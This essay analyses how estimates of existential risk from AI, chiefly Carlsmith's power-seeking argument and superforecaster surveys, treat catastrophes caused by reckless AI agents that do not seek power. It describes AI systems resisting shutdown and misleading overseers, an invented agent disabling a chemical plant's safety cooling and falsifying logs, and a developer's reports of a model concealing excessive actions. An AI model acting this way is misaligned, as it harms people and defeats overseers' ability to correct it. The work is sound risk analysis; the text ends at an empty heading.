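# How published estimates of existential risk from AI treat catastrophes without power-seeking

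## Power-seeking, recklessness and how a risk estimate counts them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's future. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have estimated its probability. Their figures differ partly because they disagree about how AI will develop, and partly because they count different disasters. Much of the concern centres on AI systems that acquire power over humans and keep it. An AI system could also do enormous harm without seeking power, by pursuing a task with too little regard for what it destroys. It is often unclear from a headline probability whether it includes such harm.

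### Existential and recoverable catastrophes

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares this with an older definition by Nick Bostrom, which lists early extinction separately from other permanent and drastic losses of the potential for a good future. She treats the two as essentially equivalent, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value.

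Existential catastrophes differ from other very large disasters in being permanent, so a death toll alone cannot settle whether a disaster is existential. One of Greaves's cases is a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, where advanced civilisation never re-emerges. That is existential even though people survive. The same war followed by two centuries of rebuilding would be only a global catastrophe, however many people it killed. (The term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, as the review *Extinction of the human species* notes, but it generally covers serious damage to human well-being on a global scale.) Permanence need not be certain. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, and argues that so small a chance should not stop it from counting as existential.

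### Misaligned behaviour, power-seeking and recklessness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls an AI system's unintended behaviour "misaligned" only when it arises from problems with the system's objectives. A system built to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned in this sense. It was trying to do what its designers wanted but wasn't competent enough. Misaligned behaviour typically looks competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to an employee giving a bad presentation.

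On this definition, misalignment can be trivial. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines Carlsmith's argument, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. Such a system is misaligned, but it is no cause for worry. Anyone who argues that misalignment would ruin humanity has to mean something much stronger by the word.

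Carlsmith uses "power-seeking" to mean active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways that its designers did not intend and that result from its objectives. Power here is roughly anything, such as money, computing capacity or influence over people, that helps many different agents pursue many different goals. His examples include hacking and making backup copies, as well as less dramatic conduct, such as misleading humans about the system's goals or resisting their attempts to monitor it, retrain it or shut it off. He contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are flawed, sends electricity to town A and none to town B in certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may be quite harmful, but the system does not try to hack into more computers or stop engineers from taking it off the grid.

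A non-power-seeking catastrophe is one that a misaligned AI system causes without trying to gain or keep power. The most likely cause is a reckless agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own initiative with too little regard for harm, or for the limits on what it may do, but without aiming at power. "Reckless agent" is a description rather than a standard term, although AI developers use similar words. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card reports a developer's tests of a model), Anthropic uses "recklessness" as loose shorthand for cases where the model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints. The company adds that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning. In its card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic still describes some conduct as "reckless and destructive actions".

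Such conduct has already occurred, though so far on a small scale. Anthropic observed earlier versions of Mythos Preview taking excessive measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently concealing them. After investigating, the company was fairly confident that the models were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, but it suggests that recklessness and concealment can occur together without any larger plan.

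In the discussion under a post titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Evan R. Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness" for catastrophic risk from misalignment. Rob Bensinger replied that a machine-learning researcher who does not feel reckless at work would conclude that the problem lay elsewhere. They were discussing the conduct of human developers, whereas "reckless agent" describes the behaviour of the AI system and leaves open who deserves the blame.

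### A chemical plant in three versions

An invented case illustrates the distinctions. A company gives an AI agent control of a chemical plant's operating settings and tells it to cut running costs. The plant stores a toxic liquid that must stay cold. The agent disables the refrigeration, which is part of the plant's safety system. The liquid boils, and the gas kills several thousand people in the next town.

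In version one, the agent misread a sensor, concluded that the tank was empty, and turned off the refrigeration to save money. Its objectives included the safety of the town, and it would have left the refrigeration running if it had read the sensor correctly. This is a failure of competence, like the bad guess about a share price.

In version two, the agent read the sensor correctly and predicted the leak, but its objectives gave weight only to cost, so the prediction did not affect its choice. This is misaligned behaviour without power-seeking. An operator who noticed in time could have restarted the cooling or shut off the agent, and the agent would not have resisted.

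In version three, the agent had the same objectives but also worked out that engineers who saw the change would reverse it and switch the agent off, so it wrote false temperatures into the plant's log. Carlsmith's list includes both misleading humans and resisting shut-off, so this version is partly a case of power-seeking. The agent tried to keep the control it had but did not try to get more.

Many cases fall between versions two and three. The agent might leave the change out of its daily report because the form has no field for it. It might silence an alarm to avoid paying for a technician's visit, which would also keep people from finding out. It might falsify the log, or copy itself to a second server in case someone wipes the first. An investigator would have to know why the agent silenced the alarm to say where cost-cutting becomes power-seeking.

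The line between versions one and two is no clearer. If the agent skipped a second sensor reading because readings cost money, its mistake was both an error of fact and a result of what its objectives left out. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of how to tell whether unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives or from other faults, and he doubts that the distinction will always be "deep or easily drawn". Not all power-seeking is dangerous on a large scale, either. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains open to human instruction.

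None of the three versions is an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovers from the loss of a town. To cause one, conduct like that in version two would have to do permanent damage across the world. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* suggests how that might happen. In one of its two stories, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, to the detriment of what they cannot, and the result could be a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the other, training produces influence-seeking behaviour that comes to dominate a system and causes sudden breakdowns. The slow story corresponds loosely to catastrophe without power-seeking and the sudden one to catastrophe with it, but Christiano expects the two problems to interact in practice.

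### What a published probability is

There has never been an existential catastrophe, so nobody can work out the probability of one by counting past cases. A published figure is a subjective credence, a number for how strongly someone believes the catastrophe will happen. Carlsmith calls his figure (about 5 per cent by 2070, later raised to above 10 per cent) subjective and unstable. He gives a number anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" makes it harder for people to see where they disagree.

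Each figure has a time horizon, which for Carlsmith's is 2070. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports Ord's best-known figure as a 1 in 6 chance that humanity's future is extinguished this century from any cause, not only AI. A later horizon can raise the probability of the same event but cannot lower it.

Some estimates are also conditional. A forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent given that very capable AI exists by 2070, and the chance of such AI at 60 per cent. If the catastrophe cannot happen without it, the unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent. Two forecasters may therefore agree even if one reports the conditional 10 per cent and the other the unconditional 6 per cent.

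Survey organisers also have to combine many credences into one number. Suppose three people answer 40, 6 and 5 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 6 per cent, but the mean is 17 per cent because the single high answer raises it.

### Dividing misalignment risk in two

Let M be the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, over some fixed horizon. Let P be the part of it that comes about through power-seeking, and N the part that comes about without power-seeking. Then

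M = P + N

and the accident share, the fraction of misalignment risk that involves no power-seeking, is

s = N / M.

If P is 8 per cent and N is 2 per cent, then M is 10 per cent and s is one fifth. Adding P and N works only if each catastrophe is counted in exactly one of them, so mixed cases like version three need a convention. The simplest is to assign a catastrophe to P whenever the system was actively trying to gain or keep power, even if the disaster would have happened anyway. N then includes only catastrophes without power-seeking, but s is a little lower than it would be under a stricter test of causes.

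M excludes misuse, because an AI system that helps a terrorist make a weapon may be doing exactly what its user wants. It also excludes war between states and pure failures of competence such as version one. A figure for "existential risk from AI" may well include all of these, in which case it is larger than M and cannot be used as an estimate of M.

Any two of the three quantities determine the third if the same people estimated both, for the same horizon and under the same condition. Subtracting one author's P for 2070 from another author's M for 2100 gives a number with no clear meaning. A shared condition doesn't change s as long as both kinds of catastrophe depend on it, because it scales N and M by the same factor.

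Averages need more care. Here are the three survey answers again, with an invented split between P and N (all in per cent):

| | P | N | M | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Respondent B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83 |
| Respondent C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Median of column | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Mean of column | 15 | 2 | 17 | 34 |

The means of P and N add up to the mean of M, but their medians (4 and 1) add up to 5, not to M's median of 6. The median of the individual accident shares is 20 per cent, and their mean is 34 per cent. Dividing median N by median M gives about 17 per cent, and dividing mean N by mean M gives about 12 per cent. A single forecaster who gave the three respondents equal weight would arrive at the 12 per cent figure. Most surveys publish medians, means or both without the individual answers, so readers can seldom choose among all four methods.

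### Four ways to treat N

Published estimates treat catastrophes without power-seeking in four ways. The right-hand column applies each one to the second version of the chemical-plant case, scaled up so that the damage is permanent and worldwide.

| Treatment | What the figure measures | Where the enlarged version two goes |
|---|---|---|
| N excluded | Catastrophe through AI power-seeking | Outside the figure |
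| N merged into M | Catastrophe from misalignment or loss of control in general | Inside the figure, with no separate number |
| N counted through its deaths | Deaths above some threshold | Inside the figure if enough people die |
| N left in a residual category | Several named scenarios, plus "other" | Probably under "other" |

Carlsmith's estimate excludes existential catastrophes caused by misaligned AI without power-seeking. He sets them aside in a footnote, chiefly because he thinks humans could contain a system that does not fight back. Excluding them is different from estimating their probability at zero, and his figure doesn't show what share of the total risk from misalignment they make up. A merged estimate gives one total for catastrophes with and without power-seeking, but the share without it could be anything from 0 to 1.

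An estimate based on a threshold of deaths counts the enlarged version two in full. It may also count misuse and war, depending on how the forecasters word the question, but it excludes a takeover that disempowers people without killing them. The "other" answer in a survey looks more promising, because it gives a number for what the named scenarios miss. That number is an upper bound on N only if respondents did not count reckless agents under one of the named scenarios, and it also includes every unrelated disaster they thought of.

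## Estimates that count only power-seeking

Carlsmith's report shows most clearly how an estimate comes to leave out N, the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI without power-seeking. He gives a probability for each step of his argument, so a reader can find the step that excludes a reckless agent. Other forecasters have since reused his premises or definitions, and most of their figures also leave out N.

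### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware, which Carlsmith calls "APS systems". A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. It can plan if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, meets this condition. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that merely writes a business plan on request.

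A system is strategically aware if its model of the world includes the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go, so it is not strategically aware.

Nothing in this definition rules out a reckless agent. A system could understand what power would do for it, make no attempt to get any, and still wreck something because its objectives gave the damage no weight. The exclusion comes later, in the premises. Each of them is about what happens by 2070, and each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true (all figures in per cent):

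| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65 | 65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 52 |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40 | 20.8 |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65 | 13.5 |
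| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40 | 5.4 |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 |

The 65 per cent for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed him. He invites readers to substitute their own forecasts. His main doubt about premise 2 is that collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work without strategic planning.

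On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need it to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and they can limit both those circumstances and its capabilities. He also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 4, he expects earlier and smaller failures to serve as warnings, and companies to have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He gives premise 5 a probability of 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the disempowerment of everyone.

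None of these numbers is firm. When he used low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. The May 2022 update raised the estimate to above 10 per cent but gave no new credences for the separate premises. The estimate still covers only existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

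### Where N drops out

The exclusion begins at premise 3. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive. The agent in version two of the chemical-plant case, which disabled the refrigeration to save money and would have let anyone switch it off, is practically PS-aligned however many people it kills. If developers found an easy way to make agents that never seek power, but no way to make them careful, premise 3 would be false, and no harm those agents caused would add to the 5 per cent.

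The trillion dollars in premise 4 is an illustration of "high-impact", not a general threshold of damage. For comparison, Carlsmith cites costs of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. To satisfy premise 4, the damage has to come from systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives. A cost-cutting agent that was not trying to gain or keep power could do as much damage as Covid-19 without satisfying the premise.

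Premise 5 requires this same power-seeking to grow until it disempowers nearly everyone. In version three of the plant case, the agent falsified the temperature log to avoid being switched off. If the damage were worldwide and permanent, the convention for mixed cases would assign the catastrophe to P, the probability of catastrophe through power-seeking. But it is less clear that the catastrophe would satisfy premise 5, because the power-seeking never grew. It only kept the engineers away for long enough, and the gas caused the damage. Carlsmith's figure may therefore miss a little of P as well as all of N.

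An appendix to the report restates the argument in positive terms, with a probability that each step goes well, and arrives at about 95 per cent. Carlsmith describes this as the chance of avoiding scenarios like the one in the report. The 95 per cent includes futures with other AI catastrophes, such as a reckless agent destroying civilisation in 2060 without seeking power, so it is not the chance that humanity gets through to 2070 without an AI catastrophe.

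### The added percentage point and the lower bound

After multiplying the probabilities of his six premises, Carlsmith says he would probably raise the result by "a percentage point or two" to cover power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit all six. This addition is therefore not the missing allowance, N. In a footnote to the same sentence, he says he is not including scenarios where AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways, or existential catastrophes from misalignment that does not involve power-seeking. Treating the addition as N would wrongly give an accident share of between one sixth and two sevenths (about 17 to 29 per cent).

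He also calls his estimate a lower bound, which invites the same confusion. The remark applies even to catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone, because these can happen when one of the premises is false. Someone might deploy a power-seeking system by accident, although it never looked attractive to deploy. Researchers might build one out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. All of these catastrophes belong to P. If Q is the product of the six premises, then

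Q ≤ P ≤ P + N = M,

where M is the whole probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. Carlsmith's lower-bound remark is about the gap between Q and P, for which he adds his point or two. The gap between P and M is N, and he gives no number for it.

Carlsmith discussed the size of the first gap with readers in the comments on his post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). One reader was worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency of estimates built on long chains of premises to come out too low. Forecasters may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and they may forget that the conclusion can hold even if a premise fails. Carlsmith replied that practically any catastrophe of this kind would satisfy premises 4 to 6, so the missing scenarios would mostly be ones where premise 2 or 3 is false. He did not think that these made up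 more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, P would be about 10 per cent, compared with the 6 or 7 per cent that his small addition implies. He also asked sceptics which other scenarios drove their own estimates, "setting aside scenarios that aren't driven by power-seeking, misaligned AI". That excluded the main concern of any reader who was mostly worried about reckless agents.

### The superforecasters' version

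Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. (A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run questions.) Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first answered on their own in September 2022. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could revise their forecasts in a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published the results (in per cent):

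| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel median, first round | Panel median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65 | 67.5 | 80 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40 | 13.5 | 5 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 | 76.5 | 40 |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
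| Overall probability | about 5 | 0.3 | 1 |

Because the panel used Carlsmith's premises unchanged, its 1 per cent estimate leaves out N, as his 5 per cent does. The two are closer on the first four premises, which together give the probability that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070: about 10 per cent for the panel and 13.5 per cent for Carlsmith. They disagree mainly about whether such damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, and whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last question as largely ethical, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. In October 2023 he wrote that the results had moved him somewhat, but not heavily, towards the panel's view.

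The panel's overall figure of 1 per cent is about five times the product of its medians. This is possible because the overall figure is the median of the forecasters' own totals, and the medians of separate premises need not multiply to it. Suppose that there are only two premises and three forecasters:

| | Premise A | Premise B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Forecaster 2 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
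| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians for the premises multiply to 1 per cent, but the median total is 9 per cent. Forecasters 1 and 2 each gave one high answer, which raised their totals, but on different premises, so the median for each premise stayed at 10 per cent. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total, as in the panel's first round, when the product was 0.9 per cent and the median total was 0.3 per cent.

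Some forecasters' totals also disagree with their own answers on the premises. In the first round, one AI expert gave answers that multiply to 0.4 per cent but put the overall probability at 15 per cent. Another gave answers that multiply to less than 0.01 per cent but put it at 5 per cent. Each total equals the forecaster's answer on premise 5, so they probably repeated a conditional probability as if it were the final one, rather than adding catastrophes from outside the premises, such as N. The survey also asked whether multiplying had given a different answer from a direct estimate, and it defined the direct estimate as covering only "worlds where all of 1-6 are true". The difference between 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent is therefore not evidence about N.

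### A question about loss of control

The same panel answered a separate question that does not use the premises. Forecasters estimated the probability that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, humanity will by 2200 be extinct or have had "its future potential drastically curtailed due to loss of control of ...". The median estimate in May 2023 was 6 per cent.

This wording covers N because it doesn't require power-seeking. How much of N it covers depends on what "loss of control" means. The phrase fits an AI takeover best. It also fits a reckless agent that does permanent damage too fast for anyone to intervene. It fits version two of the chemical-plant case less well, since the operators could have stopped that agent at any time but didn't notice that they needed to. Some forecasters would count this as loss of control, while others would say the operators had control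 and failed to use it.

The question is also ambiguous, because "due to loss of control of AGI" might apply only to the loss of potential, in which case extinction from any cause before 2200 would count. Probably few forecasters read it that way, and Carlsmith describes the result as a probability of existential catastrophe from "out-of-control AGI". Open Philanthropy describes the commission more loosely, as a forecast of how likely AGI is to cause humanity's extinction or permanently curtail its potential. Extinction caused by a terrorist's deliberate use of AGI would count under that description, but the forecasters answered the question as Good Judgment worded it.

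The 6 per cent is hard to compare with the panel's 1 per cent, so subtracting one from the other does not give N. The 6 per cent assumes that AGI has arrived and covers another 130 years, whereas the 1 per cent includes the chance that APS systems are never built. The panel also treated AGI as harder to reach than an APS system, putting the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 per cent and the chance that APS systems would be possible by then at 80 per cent. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but he is unsure whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap.

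### Other estimates with the same condition

Before the superforecasters, a group of researchers reviewed the report and completed a very similar survey. According to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, their probabilities of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. The highest answer is nearly four million times the lowest. None of that disagreement should be about reckless agents, since all of the reviewers were estimating P.

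Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arrived at a total of 77 per cent. Soares, an AI safety researcher, worked from a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 85% |
| PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
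| Deployed PS-misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares attributed most of the chance of survival to the possibility that humanity has more time than he expects. He thought even 77 per cent was a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

The short version also requires power-seeking, but a little less strictly than the long one. Read literally, its last premise would also count a system that sought power on one occasion and destroyed humanity through carelessness on another. Carlsmith offers the short version as a reformulation of the same argument, so he probably did not intend to include such cases. The difference between 5 and 77 per cent comes almost entirely from disagreement about P.

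Soares also assigned some remaining probability to catastrophes that do not quite fit the three premises, and Carlsmith asked him what they were. A summary of his reply mentions mostly the unintended deployment of power-seeking systems, plus a general category of strange and surprising exceptions. Only the general category could include N, and Soares did not give a probability for it.

However, an estimate as high as his does limit N. P and N cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so if P is 77 per cent, N and the accident share can each be at most 23 per cent. With Carlsmith's 5 per cent, the accident share could mathematically be as high as 95 per cent.

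Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming that no other catastrophe happens before APS systems are developed. Most of its members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report. Eleven members gave forecasts, which ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent. The group dropped the highest and the lowest, converted the rest to odds (25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3) and took their geometric mean. Five members had not been closely involved in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, before joining Samotsvety. Their combined forecast was 14 per cent.

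A takeover by definition involves AI systems gaining control, so the 25 per cent excludes N even without Carlsmith's premises. Samotsvety's forecasters also answered a broader question from the FTX Foundation, giving a combined probability of 38 per cent for existential catastrophe from AI if AGI exists by 2070. This figure covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including misuse and N. The member who published the forecasts said that the broader scope made a real difference to their own answer, although misaligned takeovers still accounted for most of it. The questions also differ in their conditions and time limits, so the 13-point difference between the two answers is not an estimate of N either.

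The 80,000 Hours profile argues, much as Carlsmith does, that humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals, that these systems may seek power and try to disempower humanity, and that they could succeed. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that in 2017 the organisation put the chance of "a severe, even existential catastrophe caused by machine intelligence" within a century at 1 to 10 per cent. That range included catastrophes without power-seeking and severe catastrophes that were not existential.

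In its current profile, 80,000 Hours discusses how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI is without giving a figure of its own. It says it feels very uncertain and reports other people's estimates, starting with Carlsmith's and the superforecasters'. It accurately says that the panel's estimate rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent after the forecasters had worked as a team and argued about the substance. But the panel had also gained members by then, so argument may not account for the whole change.

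Under the same heading, the profile then cites surveys with a wider scope. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI leads to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither project asked whether the AI would be seeking power. The profile thus presents 0.38, 1, 3, 5 and "above 10" per cent as answers to one question, although only the panel's 1 per cent and Carlsmith's two figures are about power-seeking.

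## The reasons given for leaving other catastrophes out

A forecaster may leave N out of an estimate because they judged it close to zero or because they never examined it. Carlsmith's case falls between the two. He says early in his report that he is focusing on "a very specific type of worry", and that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including other existential catastrophes. He never estimates N, but he gives two reasons for thinking it small: humans could probably contain a misaligned system that doesn't seek power, and few dangerous misaligned systems would refrain from seeking it.

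The reasons concern different factors in N. Roughly,

N = a × b,

where a is the probability that misaligned AI systems do serious harm without seeking power, and b is the probability that this harm then becomes an existential catastrophe. The containment argument is a reason to expect a small b, and the convergence argument is a reason to expect a small a. Either would be enough if it were strong. Suppose that a is 50 per cent and b is 1 per cent. N is then 0.5 per cent, and it is the same if a is 5 per cent and b is 10. But if a is 50 per cent and b is 10, N is 5 per cent, as large as Carlsmith's original figure for power-seeking.

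### The containment argument

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, whose damage he calls passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would try to defeat the clean-up and might be more intelligent than the people leading it. He considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy because they copy themselves, but says they also lack the relevant kind of agency.

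A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when humans intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. In his electrical-grid example, the residents of town B would notice the loss of electricity at once, and engineers could override the flawed controller without resistance from it. People might die in the blackout, but Carlsmith sees no threat to the entire future.

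Only part of this is true by definition. A system in N does not resist correction, because if it did, the catastrophe would belong to P. Whether humans notice the problem, and whether they notice in time, depends on the circumstances. Small changes to the grid example can remove the conditions that make containment easy:

| Condition | The original grid | A grid where the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
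| The system starts with little power | One controller supplies two towns | One controller supplies a continent |
| Harm is slower than correction | Town B is dark until someone overrides the controller | The controller destroys large transformers within seconds |
| Few systems fail at once | One grid has the fault | Copies of the controller run most of the world's grids, and one solar storm triggers the fault in all of them |

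None of these changes requires the controller to seek power, because humans gave it whatever power it has. The resulting blackouts might still not be existential catastrophes, but the containment argument no longer explains why.

If ten controllers each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given storm, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰. If they are copies with the same flaw and the same trigger, the chance is 1 in 100. A forecaster who treats AI failures as separate accidents could therefore badly underestimate the chance of a worldwide failure.

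People are also less certain to notice a failure than the grid example suggests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) discusses specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without achieving what the designers intended. It describes a healthcare screening system that predicted patients' future costs. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system caused this harm without seeking power, and its output did not look like a breakdown.

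Hadshar found strong evidence that specification gaming happens, but thought it unclear whether it could pose an existential risk. To cause large-scale harm, the flaw in the objective would have to be subtle enough that people still deployed the system in high-stakes settings, and the system would then have to behave in a drastically different way from what they wanted. No known case had been catastrophic by 2023. However, she cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents departed further from the intended goal when the specified goal was wrong. The departure was sometimes very sudden, which would leave less time for correction.

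The containment argument is comparative, so it supports an upper limit on b more readily than a value near zero. In Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, power-seeking that has already done a trillion dollars of damage has a 38 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe (0.40 × 0.95). If systems that don't resist are easier to stop, the chance that equally large damage without power-seeking ends the same way should be below 38 per cent. It could be far below, but a forecaster who puts it at zero has to argue that all three conditions in the table will hold.

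### Disasters that build up slowly

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that an existential catastrophe has to be one large event. She distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. On the decisive view, which she considers the conventional one, an abrupt event causes extinction or unrecoverable decline. She quotes Ord as saying that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

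On the accumulative view, AI causes many smaller disruptions, each serious in its own area. Over time they weaken democratic institutions, markets and the trust between people. Because these systems depend on one another, a modest shock, even one unrelated to AI, can eventually start a chain of failures that ends in irreversible collapse.

Accumulating damage is a problem for the containment argument because humans might contain every failure without reversing its effects. Suppose engineers repair each faulty grid controller within a week, but each blackout uses up emergency supplies that nobody replaces. A forecaster who asks only whether one failure could cause an existential catastrophe would miss the combined damage.

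Damage builds up only if it arrives faster than society repairs it. Slow harm gives people more time to act, and systems that don't seek power won't obstruct the repairs, but damage could still build up if people don't notice the decline or if no single institution is responsible for it. Kasirzadeh compares this to the story of the frog in slowly heated water. Her argument implies that it is unsafe to leave out catastrophes without power-seeking merely because no single accident looks large enough.

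It does not show that N is large, though. Kasirzadeh's smaller disruptions include cyberattacks, mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and job losses from automation. Several of these usually involve misuse, which M excludes, and only disruptions that come from flawed AI objectives could contribute to N. Gradual disasters can also involve power-seeking, for instance if AI systems acquire money and influence over decades. Kasirzadeh mainly examines how catastrophes come about and leaves their probabilities for separate investigation.

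### The convergence argument

If most dangerous misaligned systems seek power, few could cause a catastrophe without seeking it. Carlsmith bases this premise on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which concerns what he calls APS systems. These are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them. He argues that if such a system plans in pursuit of flawed objectives, we should expect by default that it will seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

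Carlsmith's reason is that power helps with almost any objective. Drawing on examples from Nick Bostrom, he says an agent usually does better if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, develops technology and acquires resources. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps.

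A grid controller with strategic awareness might predict that extra computing power would help it supply town A, and that engineers would interfere if they could. This would give it a reason to acquire the computing power and stop the engineers from interfering. Any existential catastrophe that resulted would count towards P.

Carlsmith concedes that a misaligned system need not seek power. The controller might plan cleverly to send all the electricity to town A without considering power-seeking plans. Or its objectives might be flawed but still give those plans a very low score. He thinks training could produce systems like this, because developers will presumably select strongly against any power-seeking they can observe, while other misaligned behaviour may persist.

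He doubts that it would be easy, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was able to recognise, which seems to him "a delicate dance". People seldom consider murder, but it also seldom serves their aims, and he would expect them to consider it more often if it regularly did.

Carlsmith says that if the dance did prove easy, it would be great news for existential safety, which is probably right for catastrophes that involve power-seeking. But developers who trained agents not to seek power without also making them careful would be shifting some of the risk to catastrophes without power-seeking, and safety would depend on containment. A low estimate of power-seeking risk that relies on this kind of training is therefore a poor reason to ignore the other catastrophes.

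The hypothesis also covers less than N does. It applies only to APS systems, but Carlsmith expects these to exist alongside many less sophisticated systems, "which may themselves have large impacts on the world". A controller that cannot model its own shutdown, for example, has no strategic reason to prevent it. Even an APS system may seek power only in circumstances that never arise, in which case any damage it does in ordinary use belongs to N.

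### Doubts about the theorems

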